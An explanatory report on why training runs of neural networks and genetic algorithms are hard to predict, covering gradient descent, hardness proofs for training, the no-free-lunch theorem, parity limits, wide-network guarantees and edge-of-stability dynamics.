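# Why it is hard to predict whether neural networks and genetic algorithms will learn a task, and why engineers distrust the result

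## What it means for a training run to succeed

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers. A genetic algorithm is a search method modelled loosely on natural selection. Engineers use both when they know what result they want but cannot write down the steps that produce it, as with recognising a face in a photograph or finding a stable gait for a legged robot. In both methods, a computer starts with something random, then repeatedly scores and changes it. A training run is this whole process, from the random start to the last change. Some runs produce a working solution and others, apparently set up the same way, do not. Engineers often cannot tell beforehand which they will get.

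### Training a neural network

The first layer of a neural network takes in numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph. It multiplies them by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the products, and applies a simple function, such as replacing every negative sum with zero. Each later layer does the same with the results of the layer before it, and the last layer's results are the output. The engineer chooses the arrangement of layers, called the architecture, but not the weights, which start at random values and are adjusted by training.

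To adjust them, the computer needs a measure of how wrong the output is. That measure is the loss. In the cycle that Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* describes, the system runs a batch of examples through the network, compares each prediction with the correct answer and combines the differences into one number. It then works out the gradient of the loss, written ∇L(w). The gradient is a list with one entry per weight, and each entry gives how steeply the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly. Gradient descent moves every weight a small way in the opposite direction:

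w ← w − η∇L(w)

Here w stands for all the weights, and η (eta) is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step.

A network with a single weight illustrates the rule. Suppose the output is w times the input x, and the only training example has x = 2 and the correct answer 6, so the right weight is 3. The loss is the squared error, (2w − 6)². At w = 1 the loss is 16 and the gradient is −16. With η = 0.05, the update moves w to 1.8, and the loss falls to 5.76. The next step moves w to 2.28 and reduces the loss to about 2.07, and further steps bring w arbitrarily close to 3. But with η = 0.3, the first step overshoots to w = 5.8, and the loss nearly doubles to 31.36.

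The learning rate and the batch size are hyperparameters, settings that the engineer chooses before the run. Computing the loss over millions of examples before every step would take too long, so each step normally uses a small random batch, whose gradient only approximates the gradient over all the data. Chance therefore affects the run through both the initial weights and the order of the examples. A single number, the random seed, determines both. Changing only the seed can change the result. Google tells beginners that networks with the same architecture and data can arrive at different solutions because their initial weights differ.

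### Running a genetic algorithm

John Holland invented genetic algorithms in the 1960s and developed them with his students at the University of Michigan. He wanted to study adaptation in general more than to solve particular problems, but engineers soon adopted the method. A genetic algorithm needs no gradient. It keeps a population of candidate solutions, usually strings of 0s and 1s. In each generation, the computer scores every candidate with a fitness function, selects parents at random with a bias towards the fitter ones, recombines pairs of parents by swapping parts of their strings, mutates the offspring by flipping an occasional bit, and replaces the old population with the new one.

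Melanie Mitchell, in *An Introduction to Genetic Algorithms*, a textbook of 1996, works through one generation by hand. The fitness of a string is simply the number of 1s in it, so the best possible string of eight bits scores 8. The population has four members:

- A: 00000110, fitness 2
- B: 11101110, fitness 6
- C: 00100000, fitness 1
- D: 00110100, fitness 3

The average fitness is 3. In Mitchell's selection rule, the expected number of times a string is selected as a parent is its fitness divided by that average. This is two for B, one for D, two thirds for A and one third for C. The random draw then pairs B with D and B with C, so A leaves no offspring even though it is twice as fit as C. B and D swap everything after the first bit, while B and C happen to pass on unchanged copies.

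| Parents | After recombination | After mutation | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| B and D, crossed | 10110100 | 10110000 | 3 |
| B and D, crossed | 01101110 | 01101110 | 5 |
| B and C, copied | 11101110 | 01101110 | 5 |
| B and C, copied | 00100000 | 00100000 | 1 |

Average fitness has risen from 3 to 3.5, but the best string, B, is gone. Recombination broke up one copy, and a mutation spoiled the other. (The example includes two mutations for illustration. At Mitchell's stated rate of one flip per thousand bits, a population this small would have a mutation about once in thirty generations.) The search tends to raise the population's average fitness, but it can lose any individual string, including the best, unless the engineer adds a rule that keeps the best one.

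Genetic algorithms also have hyperparameters, such as the population size and the probabilities of recombination and mutation, and Mitchell notes that success often depends greatly on them. Two runs with different random seeds generally differ in detail, so researchers tend to report averages over many runs.

### Settled, fitted, learned

People who train these systems often say that a run has "converged", and they mean different things by it. Google's *Linear regression*, a unit in a course for beginners, applies the word to a model whose loss has levelled off at the lowest possible value. Beasley, Bull and Martin (1993), in *An Overview of Genetic Algorithms*, use it for a population whose members have become nearly alike, and their outline of the algorithm stops at that point whatever the fitness happens to be. Three outcomes need separate names:

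- A run has **settled** when it has stopped changing.
- It has **fitted** when it has reached low loss or high fitness on its training task.
- It has **learned** when the result does the intended task on new cases.

The one-weight network can settle without fitting. Suppose the intended task is to output the absolute value of x, and the training examples are x = 1 and x = −1, both with the correct answer 1. The average squared error is w² + 1. Gradient descent with a small learning rate moves w towards 0, where the gradient is zero and the updates stop. The loss there is still 1, and the network outputs 0 for every input. No other weight gives a lower loss, because an output of the form wx cannot represent an absolute value.

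A run can also settle on a poor solution when better ones exist. Beasley and colleagues describe a landscape with three peaks, where height represents fitness, and a search that accepts only uphill moves. The search starts at a random point, climbs the nearest peak and stops there, even though the other two peaks are higher. Genetic algorithms can have a similar problem, called premature convergence, in which the population becomes nearly uniform before it has found a good solution.

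Suppose the same network is trained on the same task, but with x = 1 and x = 2 as the examples and 1 and 2 as the answers. At w = 1 the loss is exactly zero, so the run has fitted as well as any run can. But given x = −2, the network outputs −2 instead of 2, so it has fitted the examples without learning the task. The training loss can't be used to detect this, because both examples are as consistent with copying the input as with taking its absolute value.

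A training run can also fit its task before it settles. *Neural Smithing* (Reed and Marks, 1999) gives a small example of a genetic algorithm in which two of the four candidates reach the highest possible score after one generation, while the other two still differ from them and from each other.

An experiment by the political scientist Robert Axelrod, which Mitchell recounts, raises the question of fitting without learning on a larger scale. Axelrod used a genetic algorithm to evolve strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose every round whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get 3 points each; if both defect, they get 1 each; if only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets none. TIT FOR TAT, which cooperates at first and then copies the opponent's last move, had won Axelrod's earlier tournaments between programs that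 people had submitted. He encoded each new strategy as a string of 70 letters, kept a population of 20, and made 40 runs of 50 generations with different seeds. Fitness was a strategy's average score against eight fixed opponents, which Axelrod had chosen because scores against them predicted well how a strategy would score against all 63 entries in his second tournament.

The runs often produced strategies that scored well above TIT FOR TAT by exploiting particular weaknesses in several of the eight opponents. Mitchell warns that these strategies would not necessarily do well against other opponents. The runs therefore succeeded if the task was to beat those eight programs, but high fitness did not show that the strategies played the game well in general. The eight opponents had been a fair sample for judging strategies written by people, but they were not necessarily a fair sample for judging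 strategies evolved against them.

Researchers in this field are familiar with systems that score well without doing what was intended. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) collected first-hand accounts of surprising results from researchers who evolve programs and simulated creatures, and published 32 of them in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*. One of the paper's four categories covers cases in which the fitness function rewarded something other than what the experimenter had in mind. Neural networks have a related problem, underspecification, in which many different models score equally well on a test but behave differently in use.

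### How an ordinary program differs

Programmers write out the steps for sorting a list, and one of the simplest methods is insertion sort. It takes the items one at a time and inserts each into its place among those it has already handled. The handled part starts as a single item, so it is in order. Each step puts the new item after everything smaller and before everything larger, so the handled part stays in order, and no item is lost or duplicated. When the items run out, the handled part is the whole list, so the list is sorted. This argument covers lists of every length, and a reader can check it from the text of the program before running it.

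Software tools can carry out such arguments mechanically. *AI for software engineering* (2025) explains that the programmer writes a precise specification of what the program must do, and a verifier searches for a mathematical proof that the program meets it, without running the program. The same paper gives a reason to prefer proof to a high probability of being correct. If a system has a thousand modules, each with a 99.9 per cent chance of being correct, the chance that all are correct is about 37 per cent, assuming their errors are independent.

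Search can also produce a sorting program. *Evolving a New Feature for a Working Program* (2011) describes an experiment that began with a random collection of programs and scored each on how well it sorted lists. Scores ranged from −1, for lists always sorted in the wrong order, to 1, for perfectly sorted lists, and evolution continued until some program reached 1. The paper counts such a program as working. In this report's terms, the program had fitted, because it sorted the lists used to score it. Whether it would sort every other list is a separate question, like the one answered by the argument for insertion sort.

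Someone could read an evolved program of that sort and look for a proof. A reader can learn far less from the weights of a neural network. Often there is also no specification to prove anything against, since nobody can define exactly what makes a photograph a picture of a cat. *A Case for Specialisation in Non-Human Entities* (2025) argues more generally that learning systems are poorly suited to the kind of specification that catches bugs before deployment.

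Ordinary code can be unpredictable too. Lehman and colleagues point to a well-known result in computer science that for many programs, nobody can work out the outcome without running them. Insertion sort is easy to reason about because people designed it to be. Gradient descent and genetic algorithms select for solutions that score well, and the score normally doesn't depend on whether anyone could understand the solution.

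In his 2017 essay *Software 2.0*, the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy described how neural networks change programming. A conventional programmer writes each instruction, whereas an engineer training a neural network supplies a goal, usually a set of examples with correct answers, and an architecture that serves as a rough skeleton. A search then fills in the rest. The engineer writes the search procedure, which is an ordinary program and can be free of mistakes yet still return a poor model. *A quantitative framework for evaluating architectural patterns in ML systems* (2025) lists code, data and hyperparameters as the factors that determine a learned system's quality, whereas a traditional system's quality depends on its code.

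Karpathy was enthusiastic about the change, and some of his reasons concern predictability. Each pass through a typical network takes the same amount of computation and memory whatever the input, so the network cannot get stuck in an endless loop. This makes the resources needed to produce an answer predictable, but it doesn't guarantee that the answer is right. He also listed drawbacks, including that large networks work well without anyone being able to tell how, and that they can fail silently, for example by absorbing biases in their training data. He expected that in many applications engineers would have to choose between a 90 per cent accurate model they understand and a 99 per cent accurate one they don't.

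### An old complaint

Engineers and scientists were uneasy about this long before Karpathy's essay. In *Conventional, Neural, and Genetic Spatial Interaction Models*, a University of Leeds lecture apparently from 1997, Stan Openshaw compared several ways of modelling flows between places, including neural networks and models bred by a genetic algorithm. On a slide titled *Neural Headaches*, he called neural networks black boxes, counted more than fifty architectures to choose from, and complained that the work involved many subjective decisions and "reeks of 'black art'". He ended the list with technical problems, giving training as the example. On the next slide he added that such models allow no interpretation and need a "large element of faith".

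Openshaw also defended neurocomputing in the talk, saying that it works and was becoming mature. On a later slide he took the engineer's side, arguing that a black box can be a practical tool and that a model people understand is no help to anyone if it performs badly.

His headaches raise three questions. The first is whether anybody can know before a run that it will succeed. For the perceptron, an early and very simple network, a theorem guarantees success under certain conditions, but no comparable guarantee exists for most of what engineers train today. The second is whether anybody can explain a failed run afterwards, when the fault may lie in the data, the code, the hyperparameters or an unlucky random seed. The third is how far to rely on a run that seems to have succeeded, since low loss or high fitness shows only that the system fits the data or objective used in training.

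## What theory can and cannot promise before a run

The clearest guarantee that a training run will succeed was proved in 1962 for the perceptron, a network with a single layer of weights. Mathematicians have since proved guarantees for some larger networks. They have also proved that if a widely held assumption about computation is true, no fast method can solve every training problem. Most of these results depend on facts about the task that an engineer does not know before the run.

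### The perceptron bound

A perceptron outputs +1 if the weighted sum of its inputs is positive and −1 otherwise. Frank Rosenblatt, who introduced it in 1958, gave it a training rule that goes through the examples one at a time and changes the weights only after a wrong output. If the correct output was +1, the rule adds the example's inputs to the weights, and if it was −1, the rule subtracts them.

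An example with two inputs can be drawn as a point on a sheet of paper, and the perceptron's weights define a straight line through the origin that divides the +1 answers from the −1 answers. Suppose some such line puts every example on its correct side. Let R be the distance from the origin to the farthest example, and let γ (gamma), called the margin, be the distance from that line to the nearest example. Albert Novikoff proved that the perceptron's learning rule makes at most (R/γ)² mistakes before it classifies every example correctly. With R = 1 and γ = 0.1, the limit is 100 mistakes. The same bound holds for any number of inputs, with a flat surface in place of the line.

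*The Mathematics of AI Winters* (Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar, 2026) gives the proof, which treats the weights as an arrow that starts with length zero. Each mistake moves the arrow's tip at least γ further in the direction of a correct set of weights, so T mistakes move it at least Tγ. Each mistake also adds at most R² to the square of the arrow's length, so after T mistakes the length is at most R√T. An arrow cannot reach further in any direction than its own length. In the example, after 100 mistakes the arrow reaches at least 10 and is at most 10 long, which is just possible. After 101 mistakes it would have to reach at least 10.1 with a length of at most 10.05, which is impossible.

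The engineer usually doesn't know γ, because measuring it requires a line that separates the examples, and finding one is the purpose of the run. If γ is 0.001 instead of 0.1, the limit rises from 100 mistakes to a million.

There may also be no such line. The standard example is XOR, in which the correct answer is +1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A perceptron with weights w₁ and w₂ and a constant b would need b < 0, w₁ + b > 0, w₂ + b > 0 and w₁ + w₂ + b < 0. Adding the two middle conditions gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0, so w₁ + w₂ + b > −b > 0, which contradicts the last condition. The rule never stops making mistakes on such data. An engineer who has counted 10,000 mistakes can't tell from the count whether the margin is small or no line exists.

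### Why finding weights can be hard

A network with two layers of weights can represent XOR, but the perceptron bound does not apply to it. In the late 1980s, Blum and Rivest showed in *Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete* that even a tiny two-layer network can be hard to train. Their network has n inputs that are each 0 or 1, two hidden units and one output unit. Each unit outputs one of two values, depending on whether the weighted sum of its inputs passes a threshold. The problem is to decide whether any weights give the correct answer for every example in a given list.

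Computer scientists call a method fast, or polynomial-time, if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n² or n³. For NP-complete problems, a proposed solution is quick to check, but nobody knows a fast method that always finds one. A fast method for any NP-complete problem would yield fast methods for all of them, and most researchers believe none exists.

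Blum and Rivest started from an NP-complete problem called Set-Splitting. (Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar name a different one, 3-Dimensional Matching, but the original proof does not use it.) In Set-Splitting, the task is to divide some items between two sides so that no group on a given list ends up entirely on one side. Blum and Rivest's small example has three items, here called A, B and C, and two groups, AB and BC. They translate it into six training examples:

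| Input | Represents | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | no items | + |
| 100 | A | − |
| 010 | B | − |
| 001 | C | − |
| 110 | group AB | + |
| 011 | group BC | + |

Together, the two hidden units must cut off all three negative inputs from 000. But a unit that cuts off both 100 and 010 also cuts off 110, which is positive, because the weights that push the first two past the threshold add up. A and B therefore need different units, and so do B and C. One unit can take B and the other can take A and C, which also solves the Set-Splitting problem. In general, suitable weights exist exactly when a suitable split exists. Six more examples, using three extra inputs, rule out other ways for the output unit to combine the hidden units. A fast training method that never failed would therefore solve Set-Splitting fast.

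Stephen Judd had already proved, for larger and less regular networks, that the problem stays NP-complete even if the network needs to get only two thirds of the examples right. DasGupta, Siegelmann and Sontag (1995), in *On the Complexity of Training Neural Networks with Continuous Activation Functions*, extended the hardness result to a three-node network with a continuous function in place of the threshold. They also observed that the problem can be solved in polynomial time if the number of inputs is fixed.

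Abrahamsen, Kleist and Miltzow (2021), in *Training Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-complete*, determined the difficulty of training more precisely. The class ∃ℝ consists of problems that amount to asking whether a set of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. A very simple case is x² = 2 with x > 0, whose solution, √2, has infinitely many decimals. A harder case is whether eleven 1-by-1 squares fit into a larger square of a given size without overlapping. Mathematicians know only that the smallest such square has a side between about 3.788 and 3.878. The class includes all of NP, and most researchers think it also includes harder problems.

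Abrahamsen and colleagues proved that training is as hard as any problem in this class, even for a network with one hidden layer and three outputs, when the data consist of 0s and 1s and each unit passes on its total unchanged. They suggest that this helps explain why engineers train networks by gradient descent and not with the software that solves large NP-complete problems. Unlike gradient descent, that software can prove that no solution exists. When gradient descent ends with a high loss, better weights may or may not exist.

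Both hardness results concern the worst case. They imply that any training method will fail on some sets of examples as problems grow, but not that a given collection of photographs is one of them. Blum and Rivest also point out that a problem that is hard for one network may be easy for another. If the output unit of their network computes XOR, training is again NP-complete, at least when inputs may take three values. But a perceptron that receives both the inputs and the products of all pairs of inputs can classify any examples that this network can, and there is a fast method for training it.

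Abrahamsen and colleagues list further limits. They chose their network's connections to make training hard, required the exact minimum of the loss, and assumed exact arithmetic, whereas real computers round numbers. They think the result indicates practical difficulty but does not settle the question. Bertschinger, Hertrich and colleagues (2022), in *Training Fully Connected Neural Networks is existsR-Complete*, then proved the same hardness result for two-layer networks with all the usual connections, so the hardness does not depend on an unusual architecture.

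### Predicting the difficulty of an evolutionary search

Before running a genetic algorithm, an engineer would like a quick test of the fitness function that predicts how long the search will take. Researchers have proposed many such difficulty measures. *A Note on Problem Difficulty Measures in Black-Box Optimization* (2007), by Jun He, Colin Reeves, Carsten Witt and Xin Yao, proves that no measure, exact or approximate, can predict difficulty in general while running in polynomial time, unless standard assumptions about computational complexity are wrong.

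An artificial example helps show why it is hard to predict quickly whether a genetic algorithm will find a problem easy. Satisfiability is an NP-complete problem that asks whether some assignment of true and false to n variables makes a logical formula true. Suppose each candidate is a string of 2n bits, with fitness 1 if the first n bits satisfy the formula and the last n bits are all 1s, and fitness 0 otherwise. If no assignment satisfies the formula, every string has fitness 0, so the first one tried is already optimal. If some assignment does, at most one string in 2ⁿ has fitness 1, or about one in 10¹⁵ for n = 50, and nothing guides the search towards it. A quick measure that could distinguish these two cases would also solve satisfiability.

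The result rules out a fast measure that works for every problem. A measure may still work well on a restricted family of problems, and mathematicians have calculated running times for particular fitness functions.

In 1997, David Wolpert and William Macready published the no-free-lunch theorem, which applies to any finite set of candidates and fitness values. They proved that all search methods that never try the same candidate twice perform equally well when averaged over all possible fitness functions, with equal weight on each. Suppose there are three candidates, each with fitness 0 or 1, which gives eight possible fitness functions. Whichever candidate a search tries first has fitness 1 under four of these functions. Under two of the other four, the search first finds a 1 on its second try. Under one of the remaining two, it finds a 1 on its third try, and under the last there is no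 1 to find. These counts are the same for every search that never repeats a candidate, including one that deliberately moves away from good candidates. Wolpert had already proved a similar theorem for learning, in which no method predicts unseen cases better than any other when averaged over all possible targets.

The usual objection to the no-free-lunch theorem is that real problems are not drawn at random from all possible functions. Almost all functions on 30-bit strings have no pattern, and the shortest description of one is roughly as long as a table of its billion or so values. An engineer's fitness function comes from a short program or a physical process, and similar candidates often have similar fitness. A genetic algorithm may therefore still beat blind guessing at designing a robot's gait, but the theorem shows that any guarantee of this must rest on an assumption about the problem.

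### Parity and the limits of gradients

Gradients are nearly useless for learning a randomly chosen parity function. A parity function takes a string of n bits and returns +1 if the number of 1s in a certain subset of positions is even, and −1 if it is odd. The subset is picked at random and kept secret, and the task is to learn the function from random strings and their correct answers.

Ordinary algebra solves the problem easily. Each example gives one equation about which positions belong to the subset, and slightly more than n examples are usually enough to find the subset by elimination. A method that improves a guess gradually has far more trouble. Suppose the secret subset consists of positions 1 and 2, and the current guess is position 1 alone. The guess gives the right answer whenever bit 2 is 0, which is half the time. Any two different subsets agree on exactly half of all strings,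 so a nearly correct guess scores no better than a completely wrong one.

*Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah, 2017) analyzes networks trained to compute the parity of a secret subset of n input bits. At any fixed setting of the weights, each possible subset gives its own gradient of the average loss. The paper proves that the variance of these gradients across subsets is at most G²/2ⁿ, where G measures how strongly the network's output responds to changes in its weights. For n = 30, the gradients therefore typically differ from their average by no more than G/32,768. The sampling error of a gradient computed from a random batch shrinks only with the square root of the batch size, so reducing it to that level would take roughly a billion examples, about as many as there are different 30-bit strings.

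The bound applies to every architecture. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues tested a network with one hidden layer and ten hidden units for each input bit, which is large enough to represent any parity function. Its accuracy after a fixed number of steps fell as the strings became longer, and at around 30 bits it stayed at chance.

The difficulty comes from the random choice of subset. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that a suitable architecture can learn a parity function fixed and known in advance, such as the parity of all the bits. Their formal proof of failure assumes that the method receives each gradient with a small, arbitrary error. In *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020), Emmanuel Abbe and Colin Sandon stress that the variance argument alone does not prove that gradient descent on batches must fail. The right algorithm could reconstruct the secret subset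 from the gradients on a list of individual examples. In *Provable limitations of deep learning* (2018), they expected that carefully chosen starting weights would let gradient descent learn random parities in polynomial time. The bound is therefore strong evidence about networks with ordinary random starting weights, but weaker evidence about gradient descent in general.

### A matching limit on evolution

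Parity also cannot be learned in a formal model of evolution that Leslie Valiant proposed in 2007. In this model, an ideal function gives the best response, +1 or −1, to every situation. An organism is a function that also responds to each situation with +1 or −1, and its performance is its average agreement with the ideal, from −1 for always wrong to +1 for always right. In each generation, a mutation procedure produces a limited number of variants of the current organism, and a random sample of situations gives an estimate of how well each performs. Selection picks a variant that performs noticeably better than the current organism or, if there is none, one that performs about equally well. A class of ideal functions is evolvable if this process gets close to any function in the class within a polynomial number of generations.

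Vitaly Feldman proved in 2008 that this model is exactly as powerful as learning from correlational statistical queries. Such a learner never sees individual examples. It can only propose a function and receive an estimate of how well that function correlates with the target. When the target is a parity, the correlation is zero for every subset except the correct one, so each query about a subset rules out only that subset. Kanade (2011), in *Computational Bottlenecks for Evolvability*, reports that Valiant had already found that parities are not evolvable, even when all inputs are equally likely.

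According to Kanade, Feldman also showed that linear separators, the functions a perceptron computes, are not evolvable if the same process has to work for every distribution of inputs. No such process is guaranteed to do even slightly better than chance. A perceptron can learn these functions because its rule uses individual examples, whereas selection in Valiant's model uses only average scores.

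The limits depend partly on the performance measure. Feldman (2010), in *A Complete Characterization of Statistical Query Learning with Applications to Evolvability*, found that much more can evolve if organisms can give graded responses and their score is based on squared error. Parity still cannot evolve, because the score is still an average over situations.

A practical genetic algorithm keeps a population and recombines its members, while Valiant's basic model has a single current organism and only mutation. The model also requires success on every function in a class, with efficiency maintained as the problem grows, but an engineer has one problem of one size. For 10-bit parity there are only 1,024 subsets, so a genetic algorithm with a population of 100 could find the right one by luck within a few dozen generations. The engineer may also know enough to choose a fitness function that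 rewards partial progress. Valiant's model is still informative about tasks like parity, where a candidate's fitness doesn't indicate how close it is to a solution.

### Guarantees for very wide networks

From about 2018, mathematicians proved that gradient descent reaches the lowest possible training loss if a network has enough weights. In a very wide network, small changes to many weights add up to a large change in the output. The weights can therefore fit the data while staying close to their random starting values, and in that region the loss is shaped much like a simple bowl.

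The widths in these proofs were enormous. *Gradient Descent Finds Global Minima for Generalizable Deep Neural Networks* (Kawaguchi and Huang, 2019) compares how fast the required number of weights grows with the number of training examples, N. The last column below estimates that number for N = 50,000. It leaves out constants and smaller factors, so it shows only the rough scale.

| Required growth | Hidden layers | For N = 50,000 |
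|---|---|---|
| N² | one | 2.5 × 10⁹ |
| N⁶ | one | 1.6 × 10²⁸ |
| N⁸, times a factor for depth | any number | 3.9 × 10³⁷ |
| more than N⁶⁰ | any number | more than 10²⁸¹ |
| N (Kawaguchi and Huang) | any number | 5 × 10⁴ |

For comparison, a standard 18-layer image network with about 11 million weights classified every training example correctly on several datasets of 50,000 to 73,257 images. The earlier proofs for deep networks therefore did not cover networks of the size that people used.

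Kawaguchi and Huang's result brings the required network size down to a practical scale, but it guarantees less than the table might suggest. They proved that for each size above their limit, there is at least one network that gradient descent can train with high probability, given suitable learning rates. Other networks of the same size may not train, and the theorem includes a constant whose value they don't give. The guarantee also covers only fitting the training data, not learning from it. One of their datasets consisted of random pixels with random labels, so there was nothing to learn, yet the image network still reached 100 per cent training accuracy on it.

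The amount of training needed also depends on the task. Vempala and Wilmes (2019), in *Gradient Descent for One-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks*, analysed a network whose hidden weights keep their random starting values while gradient descent adjusts the output weights. They proved that it comes about as close to the target as the best polynomial of degree k, where the degree is the highest total power in any term (x₁x₂ has degree 2). For n inputs, the number of hidden units and the number of steps both grow roughly as n to a power proportional to k. If that power were k itself, a network with 100 inputs would need about 10⁴ hidden units for degree 2 and about 10²⁰ for degree 10. They also proved a nearly matching lower limit for every method that learns from approximate averages, so no such method can avoid this growth, even though a number of examples proportional to k log n would contain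 enough information to identify the target. Engineers usually don't know how complicated the target is before training, just as they don't know the margin of a perceptron.

Extremely deep and narrow networks can fail to learn because of how their weights are initially set. Many networks use ReLU units, which replace negative totals with zero. If all the weights in a hidden layer after the first, and all the constants added to its totals, start out negative, the layer outputs only zeros. The network then gives the same answer to every input, and gradient descent cannot change this because the gradient for that layer is zero. A layer with two units and two inputs has six weights and constants in total. If each is equally likely to be positive or negative, the chance that all six are negative is 1 in 64. In a network with 300 such layers, the chance that this happens in at least one is about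 99 per cent. With ten units per layer, the chance for each layer falls to less than 1 in 10³³. Cheridito, Jentzen and Rossmannek (2020), in *Non-convergence of stochastic gradient descent in the training of deep neural networks*, used this effect to prove that training fails when depth grows much faster than width, unless the number of random restarts also grows fast enough.

### Weights that never settle

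Many classical theorems about gradient descent prove that the weights approach a fixed point where the gradient is zero. This is often the wrong test for a neural network. Suppose a network has one weight w, a single example with input 1 and correct answer +1, and the common loss ln(1 + e⁻ʷ). The loss is about 0.31 at w = 1, 0.0067 at w = 5 and 0.000045 at w = 10. It approaches zero but never reaches it, so there is no best weight. Gradient descent keeps increasing w, but ever more slowly. With a learning rate of 1, w takes about 150 steps to rise from 0 to 5 and about 22,000 to reach 10. The network fits its example within a few hundred steps, but w grows without limit if training continues.

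*On the gradient conjecture at infinity* (Do, Jentzen and Kuckuck, 2026) cites extensive simulations and proofs for special cases, which suggest that in most training of deep networks the weights grow without bound, though slowly. Mathematicians call this divergence, but it is different from the divergence that engineers fear, in which the loss grows without limit.

Do and colleagues proved that the weights still approach a fixed direction, meaning that their proportions stabilise even if their overall size keeps growing. The theorem covers an idealised gradient descent that moves continuously instead of in steps. It also requires smooth activation and loss functions, which excludes standard ReLU units because they have a sharp corner at zero. The theorem does not guarantee a low loss, since the weights can settle into a direction that gives poor answers. An engineer has to check the loss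 itself to judge whether a run has fitted.

### Gradient descent as a general-purpose computer

In *Universality of Gradient Descent Neural Network Training*, Welper (2020) asked whether an engineer could always redesign a network so that it trains well. Suppose a computer program can calculate good weights for a network from its training examples, by any method. Welper proved that the network can be built into a larger one in which gradient descent carries out that program step by step. When training ends, the original network has the weights the program calculated.

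The first training step copies the correct answers into some of the weights. The extra part of the network then simulates a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer that can run any program. Each state of the machine corresponds to a corner of a geometric figure, and Welper shaped the loss so that each update moves from the current state's corner to the next state's corner. Some of the weights follow a modified update rule that keeps them within the figure. At the end, a switch inside the network turns on the original part.

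Gradient descent can therefore learn even a random parity function if the network is built to carry out Gaussian elimination. This doesn't contradict the bound of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, because that bound concerns gradients averaged over all possible inputs, while Welper's network stores the individual answers and calculates with them exactly.

The construction also limits prediction, because a method that could quickly predict the outcome of gradient descent on every possible network could also predict the outcome of every program that such networks can simulate. But Welper designed the network by hand and did not intend it for practical use. An ordinary loss, such as the average error on a set of labelled photographs, has no built-in mechanism for simulating programs. The theorem therefore gives no reason to think that a standard network will find good weights, or that its training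 is as unpredictable as an arbitrary program.

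## How gradient training stalls or blows up

The hardness results concern tasks where nobody knows a fast way to find good weights. Gradient descent can fail even when good weights lie close to the starting point, if its steps are too long or too short. Engineers can predict some of these failures with a short calculation, but others still surprise people training the largest models.

### The learning-rate limit

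Suppose a network has one weight w and its loss is L = ½λw², a bowl-shaped curve with its lowest point at w = 0. The curvature λ (lambda) measures how sharply the bowl bends upwards. The gradient is λw, so each step of gradient descent with learning rate η replaces w with w − ηλw, or (1 − ηλ)w. Repeating this brings w to zero only if 1 − ηλ lies between −1 and 1, so η must be below 2/λ.

With λ = 10, the limit on η is 0.2. At η = 0.19, each step multiplies w by −0.9. The weight jumps from one side of the bowl to the other, but after 50 steps its distance from the bottom is only about 0.005 times the starting distance. At η = 0.21, each step multiplies w by −1.1, and after 50 steps the distance is about 117 times the starting distance. The same rule explains why the one-weight network with loss (2w − 6)² trained well at η = 0.05 and got worse at η = 0.3. Its curvature is 8, so its limit is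 0.25.

In a network with many weights, the curvature varies by direction, and the direction with the highest curvature sets the limit on the learning rate η. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a bowl whose curvature is 20 in one direction and 1 in another. The limit for this bowl is 0.1, so at η = 0.11 the run diverges along the first direction, though it would converge along the second.

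A large difference in curvature can also make a run stall. If the shallow direction had a curvature of 0.001, gradient descent at η = 0.09 would need about 7,700 steps to halve the remaining distance in that direction. The loss would drop quickly and then plateau while the run was still far from the bottom.

### Training at the edge of stability

The largest curvature in any direction is called the sharpness. An engineer could measure it at the start of a run and set the learning rate just below the limit, but Cohen and colleagues found that sharpness tends to rise during training. When they trained a VGG image network with extremely small steps, its sharpness rose from 6.3 to a peak of 2,227.6, which lowered the limit from about 0.32 to about 0.0009. A learning rate of 0.01 would be well below the limit at the start but about eleven times the limit at the peak.

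At ordinary learning rates, the sharpness reaches the limit and stops rising. Cohen and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers on 5,000 small photographs at η = 0.01, for which the sharpness limit is 200. Once the sharpness passed 200, the weights began to swing back and forth along the steepest direction, a little further each time. After about 215 steps, the loss jumped. In a bowl with fixed curvature, the run would have diverged, but here the loss started falling again, unevenly, while the sharpness stayed close to 200. Cohen and colleagues call this regime the edge of stability. *Self-Stabilization* (2022) explains the recovery by showing that large swings along the steepest direction also move the weights towards regions of lower curvature.

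Engineers can therefore use the classical limit to tell when a run becomes unstable, but not whether it will fail. They could choose a learning rate low enough to stay below the limit throughout, but training would be slow. One network that Cohen and colleagues tested needed 3,700 steps at such a rate and 1,000 at a higher one.

They used all the training data in every step of their experiments, and said the behaviour was less clear with random batches. Researchers have since found related behaviour in language models. *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (2026) reports rising sharpness in a model with 7 billion weights. *Muon Sublates the Edge of Stability in LLM Pretraining* (2026) studies models trained with Muon, a newer method of computing the updates, and finds that a modified measure of curvature stays near a stability boundary.

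Whether the sharpness rises depends on the learning rate. In *A Journey to the Edge of Stability*, Lee and Lee (2026) trained small image classifiers for 200,000 steps at learning rates from 10⁻⁷ to about 1. At the lowest rates, the sharpness fell and the loss barely improved. At intermediate rates, the sharpness rose and the loss fell quickly. At high rates, the sharpness settled at its limit. The pattern was the same for three architectures, but the curves differed, so a rate that works for one network may leave another on a plateau.

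### Vanishing and exploding gradients

In a deep network, the steps can be too small in one layer and too large in another. A weight in the first layer affects the loss only through all the later layers, so its gradient is a product with roughly one factor per layer. If each of 50 factors is 0.8, the product is about 0.000014, and the first layer hardly learns. If each is 1.2, the product is about 9,100, and a single step can move the weights far from useful values. Engineers call these problems vanishing and exploding gradients. In a real network each factor is a matrix, which can shrink some directions and stretch others, but the product can still shrink or grow rapidly with depth.

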